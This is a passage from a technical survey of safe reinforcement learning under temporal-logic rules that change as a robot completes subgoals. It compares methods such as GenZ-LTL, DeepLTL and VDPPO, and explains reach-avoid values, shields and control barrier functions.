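The fourth formula forbids magenta and yellow until the robot reaches blue, then forbids green until it reaches yellow, with a further sequence after that. It is the only one of the four that a robot can fail irreversibly. DeepLTL succeeded in 78% of episodes and broke the rule in 12%, LTL2Action succeeded in 8% and broke it in 49%, and GenZ-LTL succeeded in 97% and broke it in 1%. This is the most relevant comparison for changing avoid sets, although it covers only one formula.

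All these results come from policies that take their average action. In DeepLTL's original LetterWorld tests, the agent instead sampled its actions from the policy. Guo and colleagues found that DeepLTL succeeds more often with sampling but also commits violations more often.

They also tested endless tasks, in episodes ten times as long as in training. For ZoneEnv, that means 10,000 steps.

| Endless task in ZoneEnv | GenZ-LTL violations | DeepLTL violations | GCRL-LTL violations |
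|---|---|---|---|
| Keep visiting blue and green, never enter yellow or magenta | 7% | 39% | 37% |
| Keep visiting blue, yellow and green, never enter magenta | 3% | 38% | 40% |
| Reach yellow and stay there, never enter another colour | 3% | 13% | 14% |

The avoid set never changes in these tasks, so the figures measure how long a robot can keep obeying the same prohibition. If the risk is constant throughout an episode, a 39% chance of a violation in 10,000 steps corresponds to about 5% in 1,000 steps. DeepLTL's high rates may therefore reflect the length of the episodes more than any difficulty specific to endless tasks. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a later benchmark from the same research group, found a similar gap in ZoneEnv, with violation rates of 4–5% for GenZ-LTL and 17–34% for DeepLTL on three families of endless tasks.

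The prohibitions change most often in the tests with longer chains. The longest chains had five stages, each with one target colour and two forbidden ones, so the robot had to switch to avoiding a new pair four times. As the chains grew, GenZ-LTL's violation rate stayed near zero and its success rate stayed high. DeepLTL's and GCRL-LTL's performance declined faster, most clearly in chains with no prohibitions, where GCRL-LTL often ran out of time because it took inefficient routes.

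### Why the current subgoal is often enough

A GenZ-LTL agent handles an unfamiliar formula as a series of familiar subgoals. With four colours, there are 32 possible first subgoals, and each subgoal can be followed by 12 others that neither target nor forbid the colour the robot is in. This gives 32 × 12⁴ possible five-stage sequences, or more than 660,000. DeepLTL has to generalise from its training sequences to all the others, including longer ones. GenZ-LTL only has to learn the 32 subgoals, and the automaton supplies them in the right order.

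Merging the readings reduces even those 32 to a single kind of problem. Guo and colleagues tested the trained agent on three-stage tasks with colours it had never seen. Its success rate was 96% with the original four colours, 94% with six, 91% with eight and 93% with ten. The violation rate never exceeded 3%. Methods with a fixed code for each colour cannot handle new colours without retraining, even if red merely replaces blue.

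The safety constraint's contribution is harder to determine. Guo and colleagues ran an ablation in which a forbidden zone always lay between the robot and its target. Without merging, their method was still safer than DeepLTL, and merging improved it further. They attribute the first gain to the constraint, but the two methods differ in other ways too, and these tasks had only one stage, as in ¬magenta U blue. They did not isolate the constraint's effect by testing a version of GenZ-LTL that keeps the single subgoals and the merged readings but uses an ordinary penalty.

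The formula's role is clearer here than in the ACQL experiments, where a programmer could have supplied one bit of memory by hand. Nobody can prepare the stages and avoid sets of 660,000 tasks in advance, so an automaton translator produces them as each task needs them. This works the same way whether the agent has learned from penalties, like DeepLTL, or from a constraint.

### What the agent gives up

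An agent that sees only the current subgoal cannot prepare for the next one. If two blue zones are equally close, it has no reason to prefer the one nearer to yellow. On the earlier zone formulas, successful runs took an average of 255 steps with GenZ-LTL and 220 with DeepLTL. On the harder formulas, GenZ-LTL took 409 steps and DeepLTL took 505, probably because DeepLTL had not been trained on such long sequences.

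Besides taking longer routes, the agent may report failure on a task that it could have completed. Guo and colleagues remark that this can happen because the agent chooses each subgoal greedily, which can rule out the solution. For instance, it may end up in a place where the next prohibition leaves no way out. If the agent may restart in the same layout, they suggest that it try the possible sequences of subgoals one by one, but this isn't possible when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot has spilled paint.

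Their experiments hardly test this weakness, because entering a zone in ZoneEnv changes only the stage of the task. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) introduced a version in which all green zones vanish for the rest of the episode as soon as the robot enters a purple one. Suppose the robot has to visit all four colours in any order. The formula contains no prohibition, but purple is in effect forbidden until the robot has visited green. The avoid set computed from the automaton doesn't include purple, because the automaton doesn't describe how the environment behaves.

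Jackermeier and colleagues compared the methods in this version. GenZ-LTL levelled off at a success rate of 70.0% and GCRL-LTL at 66.9%, while DeepLTL reached 83.6%. StructLTL, the method proposed in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, reached 92.7%. Both DeepLTL and StructLTL give the policy the whole sequence of subgoals, but StructLTL writes each reach and avoid condition as a small logical formula.

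Access to the whole task is not enough, though. SemLTL (*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, 2026) gives the policy a description of what remains to be done at each stage of the automaton, but it reached only 67.5%. LTL2Action, which also receives the whole remaining formula, reached 44.2%.

In a simpler test that isolates the effect, the agent first has to step onto one of two one-way conveyor belts. Most of its subgoals lie along both belts, but the last is at the end of only one. Agents using GenZ-LTL or GCRL-LTL chose the right belt half the time, no better than chance. Most of the methods that give the agent the whole task still had high success rates with 32 subgoals in a row. When the agent also had to find the belts and search the rooms behind them, these methods did much worse as the sequence grew, and in some training runs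 the agent never found a reward.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

Earlier papers used different tasks, code and training settings, so their scores are hard to compare. In *Jaxolotl*, published in September 2026, Jackermeier and colleagues reimplemented six methods in common software. They trained each method ten times and ran 512 episodes per formula. The table gives success rates in percent for tasks with an end. In the arm world, a simulated robot arm must move its gripper through coloured spheres.

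| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL, merged readings | 99 | 100 | 100 | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, full readings | 93 | 96 | 45 | 84 |
| StructLTL | 90 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| GCRL-LTL | 94 | 93 | 55 | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87 | 92 | 51 | 80 |
| SemLTL | 79 | 83 | 51 | 83 |
| LTL2Action | 42 | 43 | 4 | 34 |

The result confirms GenZ-LTL's lead on the letter and zone tasks. It comes from the DeepLTL and StructLTL group, which had no reason to favour a competitor. Standard ZoneEnv no longer separates the best methods well, since five of the seven rows are above 90%.

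The most informative comparison is between the first two rows, where both versions of GenZ-LTL use the same constraint and observe one subgoal at a time. On the arm, the version with full readings succeeded in only 45% of episodes (±22 points), no better than DeepLTL with its penalty, so most of GenZ-LTL's success on the arm depends on the merged readings. The table doesn't show whether the constraint makes the arm safer, because it doesn't separate violations from episodes that ran out of time.

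Jackermeier and colleagues kept the arm's test tasks the same but added more coloured spheres in training, which widened the gap. Only GenZ-LTL with merged readings was unaffected. With eleven colours, GCRL-LTL and the version of GenZ-LTL with full readings had lost most of their success rate. StructLTL was the best method without merging for up to nine colours, then fell sharply. Jackermeier and colleagues think the main difficulty is learning which readings belong to which colour. Merging skips this step because a person has already matched the readings to the colours.

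They conclude that none of the six methods can plan ahead, handle many propositions and work without hand-made preprocessing all at once. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests another new method, RGTN, on avoidance tasks in the letter and zone worlds, but the common benchmark does not include RGTN.

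## Drones that herd and deliver: planning for the next prohibition

A drone has to pick up a parcel at one of two depots and take it to a customer. It may fly over the school playground only when it isn't carrying a parcel. One depot is a landing pad in the middle of the playground, two moves from the hangar where the drone starts. The other is at the station, five moves from the hangar. The customer lives one move from the station and one from the playground.

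An agent that considers only the current subgoal flies to the school pad, because the pad is closer and nothing is forbidden yet. Picking up the parcel closes the playground, which surrounds the pad, so the drone must either break the rule or stay on the pad forever. GenZ-LTL has this weakness because it chooses subgoals greedily. An agent can't get trapped this way when a subgoal only lifts prohibitions, because everything that was allowed before is still allowed afterwards.

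In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) avoid the trap by changing the target of the first stage from any depot to one from which the drone can still deliver the parcel without crossing the playground. Finding out which depots qualify requires solving the second stage first.

### The reach-avoid equation

The second stage is a reach-avoid problem, the problem of reaching one set of states without first entering another. Each state x has two margins. The number r(x) is positive at the goal and negative elsewhere, and q(x) is positive where the drone may be and negative where it may not. The value V(x) is the best robustness the drone can achieve from x, and it satisfies

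V(x) = min{ q(x), max{ r(x), V⁺(x) } }

where V⁺(x) is the highest value among the states the drone can move to next. The maximum means that the drone can be at the goal now or get there later. The minimum means that nothing it does later can make up for a violation now.

In the table, r is 1 at the customer and −1 elsewhere, and q is −1 over the playground and 1 elsewhere. The last column gives the discounted sum, with γ = 0.9, of an ordinary reward of 10 for the delivery and −5 for entering the playground.

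| Position of the drone with the parcel | r | q | Reach-avoid value | Discounted sum from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (task over) |
| Station | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Playground | −1 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| School pad | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The station gets its value from the adjacent customer. The playground is also next to the customer, but its q of −1 caps its value. The school pad can get its value only from the playground. In the discounted sum, by contrast, the delivery outweighs the penalty, so the pad has a positive value and the drone flies across the playground.

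The margin for the first stage's target is now the smaller of the margin for being at a depot and the second-stage value at the same location. This margin is 1 at the station and −1 at the school pad, so the pad no longer counts as a target.

A summed reward can also avoid the trap. If the agent learns on product states, the value of a first-stage state includes what happens in the second stage. From the hangar, the station route is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 and the school route is worth 7.29 − 0.81p, where p is the penalty, so the drone chooses the station whenever p is above 1.71. As in the corridor, a longer detour would need a larger penalty. The trap therefore comes from solving the stages separately, not from summing rewards. With the reach-avoid value, nobody has to work out these thresholds.

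### What the discount does

The plain equation has a flaw if the drone can hover. On the school pad, V⁺ then includes the value of the pad itself, so V = 1 satisfies the equation just as well as V = −1. With V = 1, the drone would count as able to deliver now only because it would count as able to deliver one step later, and so on forever. A discount removes the false solution:

V(x) = (1 − γ) · min{ r(x), q(x) } + γ · min{ q(x), max{ r(x), V⁺(x) } }

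For any γ below 1, the only solution for the pad is −1, and as γ approaches 1, the discounted values approach the true ones. Sharpless and colleagues take this equation, and a similar one for pure avoidance, from Fisac and colleagues (2019) and Hsu and colleagues (2021). Those papers brought ideas into reinforcement learning from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes which states a system can reach or avoid. ACQL uses the avoidance equation to update its safety value.

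Discounting could make a robot heading for a violation look safe in ACQL, whereas in the reach-avoid equation it makes feasible tasks look impossible. With the margins above, a goal that is n unobstructed moves away has a value of 2γⁿ − 1. At γ = 0.9, this value is negative for any goal seven or more moves away, even though the drone can reach it.

This is often harmless because the drone only has to rank its options. If the station is 12 moves from the hangar instead of five, the legal route is worth −0.49, still better than the −1 of the school route. But suppose q measures how far the drone intrudes, and the school route only clips the edge of the playground, with a margin of −0.1. The forbidden route is then worth −0.41, and the drone takes it. At γ = 0.99 the legal route is worth 0.76, and no route that breaks the rule can have a positive value. In the February preprint of the same paper,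 Sharpless and colleagues write that such equations enforce safety without tuning. That is true of the exact values, but a learner still depends on the choice of γ and the scale of the margins.

The value is capped by q even at the goal, so the equation matches the version of "until" in which the prohibition still applies at the step when the agent reaches the goal.

### Robustness as a reward for the whole trajectory

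Before reachability values were used in reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) used robustness more directly. After each episode, a program computes the robustness of the whole trajectory, and the agent receives this number as its only reward.

One of their tests is an early example of an avoid set that changes in both directions. A simulated arm with three joints had to touch a red, a green and a blue goal in that order. Green and blue were forbidden until red, and blue was forbidden until green. Once the arm had visited a goal, it could not return to it. There were also three obstacles to avoid throughout. (As written, this last rule has nearly the same flaw as the clean-kitchen rule, since it allows the arm only one step at a goal.)

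Li and colleagues compared the robustness reward with two hand-designed ones. The first gave 5 for visiting the goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 for touching an obstacle. The second was a weighted sum of distances to goals and obstacles, with weights chosen by grid search. On the task with three goals, the robustness reward did much better than the weighted distances, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed-value reward. On a simpler task with one goal and two obstacles, the weighted distances did about as well as robustness.

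The comparison somewhat favours the robustness reward, because it scores every policy by robustness, which only that reward was designed to increase. A test on a real robot avoids this problem. A two-armed Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster, keeping its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open from then on. It learned from 800 attempts of about six seconds each. The policy trained on robustness then succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained on a hand-made reward never learned when to open the gripper.

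Li and colleagues attribute the success to the minimum in the robustness formula. At any time, only the requirement with the smallest margin affects the reward, so the robot works on that requirement. This also means the margins need comparable scales. The gripper position ran from 0 to 100, and the researchers had to rescale its margins by hand to match the others. Otherwise the robot might have worked on only one requirement.

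The other drawback is that the reward arrives only at the end, so Li and colleagues could not assign credit to individual steps as they could with the hand-made rewards. The reach-avoid equation solves this problem for a single "until" because it computes the same robustness one step at a time. A task with several goals needs several such equations, and the question is how to connect them.

### Two goals with a prohibition each

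A household robot has to stay out of the storeroom until it has the key, and off the carpet until it has washed its wheels at the tap. It may do the two errands in either order. Sharpless and colleagues turn a task of this kind into a single "until":

(q₁ U r₁) ∧ (q₂ U r₂) ≡ (q₁ ∧ q₂) U [ (r₁ ∧ (q₂ U r₂)) ∨ (r₂ ∧ (q₁ U r₁)) ]

Here r₁ means the robot has the key, q₁ means it is outside the storeroom, r₂ means it is at the tap, and q₂ means it is off the carpet. The two sides are equivalent because the robot must reach one goal first or both at once. Until then, both prohibitions apply. When the robot reaches one goal, that goal's prohibition ends and the other "until" remains.

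The next step is to replace each remaining "until" with its value. The robot's target becomes

max{ min{ r₁, V₂ }, min{ r₂, V₁ } }

where V₂ is the value of "no carpet until the tap" and V₁ is the value of "no storeroom until the key". In words, the robot should get the key in a place from which it can still wash its wheels under the carpet rule, or wash its wheels in a place from which it can still get the key under the storeroom rule.

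Suppose the key is in the porch and the tap is in the storeroom. The robot must fetch the key first because the storeroom is still closed. If the key were in the middle of the carpet instead, the robot would have to reach each goal before it was allowed to reach the other, so the value would be negative from the start.

When a robot with three goals reaches one, it is left with a task with two goals, and then a task with one. It needs one value for all three goals, three values for the pairs and three for the single goals, or seven in total. N goals need 2ᴺ − 1 values, one for every set of goals that could remain. A permanent prohibition adds one more value, for staying safe after the last goal. If the order of the goals is fixed, as in the parcel delivery, N values are enough.

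The decomposition relies on a few rules about when a value can replace part of a formula. The most important is that replacing p′ in "p until p′" with a state from which the agent can achieve p′ doesn't change the value. This rule also covers a prohibition imposed by the first subgoal, because p′ can contain its own "until", as it does at the depot. Another rule splits "or" into separate values. The rule for "and" applies only if one of the two conditions, such as being at a depot right now, doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

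### Why "reach" and "avoid" cannot be learned apart

Learning one value for reaching the goal and another for avoiding the hazard, then taking the smaller of the two, would be simpler but fails. Sharpless and colleagues show why with the example of a canoeist who wants to reach the far bank without hitting a rock, when every route across the river hits one.

| Plan | Margin for reaching the bank | Margin for avoiding rocks | Smaller margin |
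|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cross | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best available | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Each requirement is achievable on its own, so the smaller of the separate values is 1. The combined task has a value of −1 because the separate values come from different plans, and the canoeist can follow only one. The combined value cannot exceed the smaller separate value, and the two are equal only if a single plan can achieve that margin on both requirements.

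When an agent's prohibitions change, combining a policy trained only to reach blue zones with an estimate of how safely the agent could move if it had nothing to do may therefore make an infeasible task look feasible. This problem arises when the agent can choose among trajectories. It doesn't affect robustness itself, which measures one given trajectory.

*Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman formulations*, an earlier paper from the same group, derives the correct equations for two basic combinations: reaching a goal while always avoiding a hazard, and reaching two goals. The decomposition into 2ᴺ − 1 values generalises both.

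### A correct value that leads nowhere

Correct values don't always determine which action the agent should take. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So et al.) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. The agent can move to either state at every step, and its task is to visit state 1 at some point. From state 0, moving to 1 and staying in 0 have the same value, because the agent can still visit state 1 later. An agent that picks an action with the highest value may therefore stay in state 0 forever and never complete the task.

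The proposed solution is for the agent to find the shortest time in which it can still achieve the best possible score, and then act to meet that deadline. For tasks with several parts, the agent also has to remember enough of its history to know when to move on to the next part.

Discounting also breaks the tie between moving at once and waiting. With margins of 1 in state 1 and −1 in state 0, and γ = 0.9, moving at once is worth 0.8 and waiting one step is worth 0.62. So although discounting wrongly made distant goals look impossible, it keeps the agent from putting them off.

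### One pair of networks for all the values

Sharpless and colleagues built the learning algorithm VDPPO on the decomposition. It is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains a policy network together with a value network and keeps each change to the policy small.

A translation program first turns the formula into a graph with one node for each value. For the task "reach a, reach b and never touch the wall", the graph has four nodes: one for reaching both goals, one for each goal on its own, and one for avoiding the wall. Each node depends on the nodes for the tasks that would remain after the next goal is reached.

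The earlier dual-objective method had a separate policy and value network for each node, which is impractical with dozens of nodes. VDPPO uses one policy network and one value network for the whole graph, and both take the current node as an input. In the preprint's comparison, shared networks had almost the same success rate as separate ones, and sharing sped up training by a factor of nearly the number of nodes.

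During training, the program runs simulated episodes for every node. It computes each node's learning target from that node's equation and the current estimates for the nodes it depends on. In the delivery example, the program would train the first-stage value on a rough estimate of the second-stage value while the second stage was still improving. The alternative would be to finish training the last stage before starting on the previous one.

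When the trained agent runs, it starts at the node for the whole task. Each time it satisfies the condition for moving on, it switches to the node for what remains. The current node is therefore a memory of progress, like the stage of an automaton. The method replaces the summed reward, but the agent still needs this memory, even though Sharpless and colleagues present the method as an alternative to cumbersome automata.

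Some tasks have no last stage. If a courier has to keep visiting a customer forever, the task's value must be defined in terms of itself, because the courier has to reach the customer in a state from which, after the next step, it can do the same again. The ordinary discounted equation may not give a single answer here, so Sharpless and colleagues introduce a third equation for such loops and prove that it does. When there are several recurring goals, the program arranges them in a ring. The order of the ring doesn't affect the undiscounted value, since the agent has to return to every goal, but discounting favours short loops.

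### Simulated tests

The simulations covered four kinds of task. In the simplest, a point with momentum had to visit several targets without hitting buildings. In the herding task, two herders had to drive a flock through a narrow gap and keep it at a target. In the delivery task, two small robots had to keep visiting changing addresses and returning to a slow supply truck. In the last task, a robot arm had to put a cube in a drawer and close it. The herding, delivery and arm tasks were larger, with states of 30, 18 and 39 numbers respectively.

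There were four baselines:

- LCRL, which gives the agent the stage of a task automaton. Sharpless and colleagues implemented it with PPO and the same settings as VDPPO.
- TL-MPPI, which samples many possible trajectories and improves the ones with the highest robustness.
- PPO with robustness as the reward.
- PPO with a recurrent network, which can learn its own memory.

Sharpless and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 256 starting positions. VDPPO had the highest success rate on all three larger tasks, by a wide margin. They observe that the baselines were too cautious in herding and delivery. On the arm task, the baselines started better but failed to complete the sequence.

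In the point-robot test, every method could reach a single target. VDPPO could also reliably reach up to 128 targets in a fixed order. In the preprint's version of this test, LCRL and TL-MPPI succeeded at most 40% of the time with five targets. Sharpless and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that, without the decomposition, an agent has little to learn from except completing the whole sequence at random, and the chance of doing so falls exponentially with the sequence's length.

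Some of the improvement may come from additional practice in the late stages rather than from the minimum and maximum in the equations. VDPPO runs episodes for every node, so it practises the last target as often as the first. An agent rewarded only for finishing the sequence has to get through the early stages before it can practise the late ones. CRM addresses the same problem with ordinary summed rewards by reusing each move in every stage. The baselines included neither CRM nor LCRL with episodes that start in random stages, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

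The tests also leave out prohibitions that change when a goal is reached, which are what make the theorem interesting here. Buildings and collisions are forbidden throughout, so reaching a goal never lifts a prohibition. The tests come closest to imposing one at the end of the herding task, when the flock has to reach the target and then stay there. The decomposition treats this like the choice of depot. Arriving counts only if the herders can keep the flock there from then on, so they have no reason to chase it in from an angle that lets it run out the other side.

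### Herding and delivering with real drones

For the hardware tests, Sharpless and colleagues used small Crazyflie drones and a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. A tracking system measured all positions, and a laptop ran the policy and sent velocity commands to the robots.

In the herding test, one drone and the Go2 had to herd three other drones, the "sheep". The sheep followed a fixed rule and moved away from whatever was nearest. The formula was

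F(gate ∧ F through) ∧ FG home ∧ G ¬collision

The flock had to gather in front of the gap, pass through it, and eventually reach the target and stay there, all without collisions. The two herders started on the opposite side of the gap from the flock. They divided the work without being programmed to. The drone flew through the gap to collect the sheep while the slower Go2 waited. As the flock came through, the Go2 stepped aside, then moved quickly to stop the sheep from scattering.

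In the delivery test, two drones each had to keep visiting a target, which jumped to a new random place after every visit, and keep returning to the Go2 for supplies. Obstacles confined the Go2 to the middle of the arena, which was a no-fly zone for the drones, so they could meet only near the zone's edge. The Go2 learned to anticipate where the next drone would come from and moved towards it, and the drones completed their trips without crashing.

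The delivery formula requires only that the drone visit its targets infinitely often and the Go2 infinitely often, so a drone that made ten deliveries in a row before returning for supplies would also satisfy it. To require a resupply between deliveries, the designer would have to forbid the next target after each delivery until the drone had been back to the Go2. The hardware task would then have an avoid set that changes with every delivery and every resupply.

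These tests show that the policies work outside simulation with several different robots at once. Sharpless and colleagues describe what the robots did rather than how often they succeeded over repeated trials, so the tests are weaker evidence of reliability.

### Many goals and uncertain moves

The number of values is a serious limit when the goals can be reached in any order. Ten goals need 1,023 values and twenty need more than a million. Sharpless and colleagues compare this growth to the travelling salesman problem and point out that task automata grow in the same way, so LCRL has the same difficulty. They suggest training on only part of the graph, which would leave out some possible orders. GenZ-LTL avoids the growth by learning single subgoals, so it has no protection against the school pad. An agent that looked two subgoals ahead would recognise that trap with much less computation,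 though it could still get stuck in a longer chain of prohibitions.

VDPPO also does not account for running costs such as energy. Graded margins can produce odd behaviour, such as a robot reaching its target and then driving far away from every obstacle to increase its safety margin. Sharpless and colleagues mostly use margins that are simply positive or negative, which removes this incentive but gives the learner less guidance.

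The theory also assumes that each action has one certain outcome, and computing the values exactly requires a model of those outcomes. VDPPO needs only a simulator to train in, but the proofs behind its equations still assume certain outcomes. Sharpless and colleagues note that their equalities become inequalities when outcomes are random and the agent maximises an average, though they add that similar training has worked in practice.

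The rule for "or" can give the wrong value. Suppose a gust will carry a drone to the east or the west bank with equal probability, and the drone may land on either one, so it is certain to succeed. If success counts as 1 and failure as −1, the task "land on the east bank" has an average value of 0, and so does "land on the west bank". The rule takes the larger of the two, which is 0, but the true value is 1.

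The same can happen when the designer plans for the worst wind instead of the average. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), a drone flies over water near an L-shaped landing pad, in gusts that last up to ten seconds and are too strong to fight. It has to either reach the pad without entering a dead zone or stay out of the dead zone throughout. From some positions, it can guarantee that it will do one or the other, but it can't guarantee either one specifically. This could not happen in still air, where a drone that can do one or the other has a fixed plan for one of them. In the wind, it can wait to see which way the gust blows before committing. Splitting the task into two values, one for each option, would classify those positions as hopeless.

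## Shields that block different actions at different stages

ACQL, GenZ-LTL and VDPPO learn which actions break a rule by trying them in a simulator, where a violation does no harm. A robot that learned in a real flat would set off the storeroom alarm repeatedly before it learned to fetch the key first. A larger penalty doesn't help at the start, because the agent can learn from a penalty only after receiving it.

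A shield blocks or replaces an agent's actions when they could break the rule in force, so the agent can learn without breaking it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning.

### A water tank, an automaton and a game

Their running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, so opening the valve temporarily forbids closing it. The agent tries to save energy and has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

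The construction has four parts:

- A safety automaton tracks the rules. Its stages record the valve's setting and how recently it changed, and it has a failure state.
- An abstraction, or coarse model, lists the ways the water level can change. It contains no probabilities, but it must include everything that can happen.
- A game combines the two. In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the model permits, then the player chooses an action. The player loses on reaching the failure state.
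- A monitor follows the current stage and model state while the agent runs, and looks up the allowed actions.

An action is allowed if it leads to a state in the game's winning region, the set of states from which the player can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. To find this region, a program starts with all states that aren't failures. It then repeatedly deletes every state in which some observation leaves the player with no action that stays within the remaining set, until no more can be deleted.

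The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. For the same reason, the shield forbids closing the valve at 3 litres.

The recipe of Manganaris and colleagues finds only immediate violations, so it would miss both cases. The winning region is closer to the viability kernel of Massiani and colleagues. It is computed for the worst behaviour that the model permits, and the stage is part of the state.

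Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. They also prove that it blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. Both results depend on the model. If a pipe bursts and the water level changes in a way the model excludes, this counts as a win for the player in the game, and the guarantee no longer applies.

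### Allowed moves before and after a subgoal

Suppose a robot has to take a tin of paint to the workshop. One tin is in the garage and another is in a cupboard. The hall opens onto the garage, the workshop and a carpeted living room, and the only way to the cupboard is across the carpet. The robot must stay out of the workshop until it has the paint. After that, it must keep off the carpet and reach the workshop within three moves, before the tin starts to drip. It picks up a tin as soon as it reaches one, and it may use a move to wait.

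| Place | Stage | Moves that break no rule at once | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | no paint | garage, carpet, wait | garage, carpet, wait |
| Carpet | no paint | hall, cupboard, wait | hall, wait |
| Hall | paint, two moves left | workshop, garage, wait | workshop, wait |
| Cupboard | paint, three moves left | wait | none |

In the hall, once the robot picks up the paint, it is allowed in the workshop but no longer on the carpet. A shield that checked only the current stage's avoid set would follow the third column and let the robot into the cupboard, where it would be trapped like the drone on the school pad.

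The program finds this trap by solving the game backwards. With one move left in the cupboard, both waiting and crossing the carpet lead to failure, so the program deletes that state. It then deletes the state with two moves left in the cupboard, and then the one with three. Entering the cupboard now leads outside the winning region, so the shield blocks it. The shield uses a map of the building as well as the automaton, so the robot doesn't have to get stuck to learn this.

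Without the three-move deadline, however, the shield would let the robot enter the cupboard. The robot could wait there forever without breaking a rule, so the cupboard would be in the winning region. Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, which are requirements whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps. Failure to deliver the paint can be detected this way only if there is a deadline. The reach-avoid value of Sharpless and colleagues would rule out the cupboard with or without a deadline because it also depends on reaching the goal.

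For the same reason, a shield for (¬storeroom) U key enforces only the weak "until", so the reward has to give the robot an incentive to fetch the key.

### Barrier functions for continuous movement

The game needs a finite list of states and actions. For robots that move continuously, control engineers use a control barrier function b, which is zero or positive where the robot may be and negative elsewhere. The controller has to satisfy

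db/dt + αb ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. This condition lets b fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If b is the distance to the storeroom and α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 0.2 metres away. If the agent asks for more speed, the controller makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition.

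An automaton can determine which barrier applies, for example by removing the storeroom's barrier once the robot has the key. Adding a barrier is harder than removing one, because the new barrier may already be negative when it takes effect. Each stage's barrier therefore has to keep the robot where the next stage's barrier can start at zero or above, just as the shield kept the robot out of the cupboard.

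Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barriers to enforce tasks with deadlines and moving targets throughout training. They write the tasks in signal temporal logic, which attaches time windows to the operators. In their first task, a robot earns rewards for watching a goal region but has to visit one of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps:

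G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger₁ ∨ charger₂)

Their barrier measures spare time:

b = τ − (d + vτ)/(u − w)

Here τ is the time left, d the distance to the charger, v the charger's top speed, u the robot's top speed and w the strongest disturbance. Suppose the charger is 20 metres away and can move at 0.2 metres per second, and the robot has 60 seconds left. In the worst case, the charger retreats for the full 60 seconds and the robot has to travel 32 metres. If the robot can move at 1 metre per second against a disturbance of up to 0.1 metres per second, the trip takes 35.6 seconds, leaving 24.4 seconds to spare.

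When there are several targets, the program finds an order in which the robot can reach them all on time. It computes a barrier for each target, including the worst-case trips between targets, and enforces the smallest one. This keeps the robot from spending so long on the first target that it misses the second. When the robot reaches a target, the program removes it from the list. If the next visit has alternatives, such as two chargers, the program picks the one that leaves the most spare time.

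At each step, the agent proposes a velocity, the program adds the smallest necessary correction, and the agent learns from the velocity the robot actually used. The program works with any standard learning algorithm.

Neither of the paper's two test formulas contains an explicit prohibition, but the deadline implies one: the robot must avoid any state from which it can't reach a charger in time. The set of states to avoid grows as the deadline approaches and shrinks after each visit to a charger.

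Yüksel and colleagues describe their learning as model-free, but their barrier depends on assumptions about movement. The robot must be able to move immediately in any direction, and there must be known limits on its speed, the targets' speeds, and the size of disturbances. The robot must also measure the targets' current positions and velocities, though it doesn't need to know where they will go. Each training episode must start from a state in which the task is feasible.

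Even then, the robot may be late. If its speed limit makes the barrier condition impossible to meet, the program relaxes the condition by some amount ε. The paper's theorem shows that b then never falls below −ε/α, which limits the delay. But the program chooses ε as it runs, and the theorem gives no upper bound on ε.

In training, the robot met the charging requirement in 99.56% of the 300-step episodes. The second task had two randomly moving targets. The robot had to reach the first within 60 steps and the second between steps 150 and 180, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a moving charger at least every 110 steps. It succeeded in 95.2% of episodes, and Yüksel and colleagues report that most failures were late arrivals. Reaching a charger late may do no harm, unlike entering the storeroom early.

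### When any action might go wrong

A classical shield blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a violation. If the robot's wheels can always slip, the shield may block nearly every action. An alternative is to allow violations up to some probability, but this changes what a shield can achieve.

One common design blocks an action if it adds too much risk compared with the safest one available. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that such shields give no safety guarantee, because several small risks can add up to more than the overall risk limit. They also prove that no shield can keep every agent within the limit without restricting some acceptable policy.

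For example, a robot restarts after a power cut in room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a safe exit and a forbidden one, and the designer tolerates a violation in at most half of all episodes. A policy that uses the forbidden exit only in room A is acceptable, and so is one that uses it only in room B. To permit both policies, the shield has to allow the forbidden exit in both rooms. But an agent could then use it in both rooms and commit a violation in every episode, which exceeds the limit. The shield observes only the current episode, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room.

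A shield with a limit on risk has to block some acceptable behaviour. The actions it may allow can also depend on the risks the agent has already taken, which are not recorded in the agent's position or the stage of the task.

### RECREG: handing over to a backup policy
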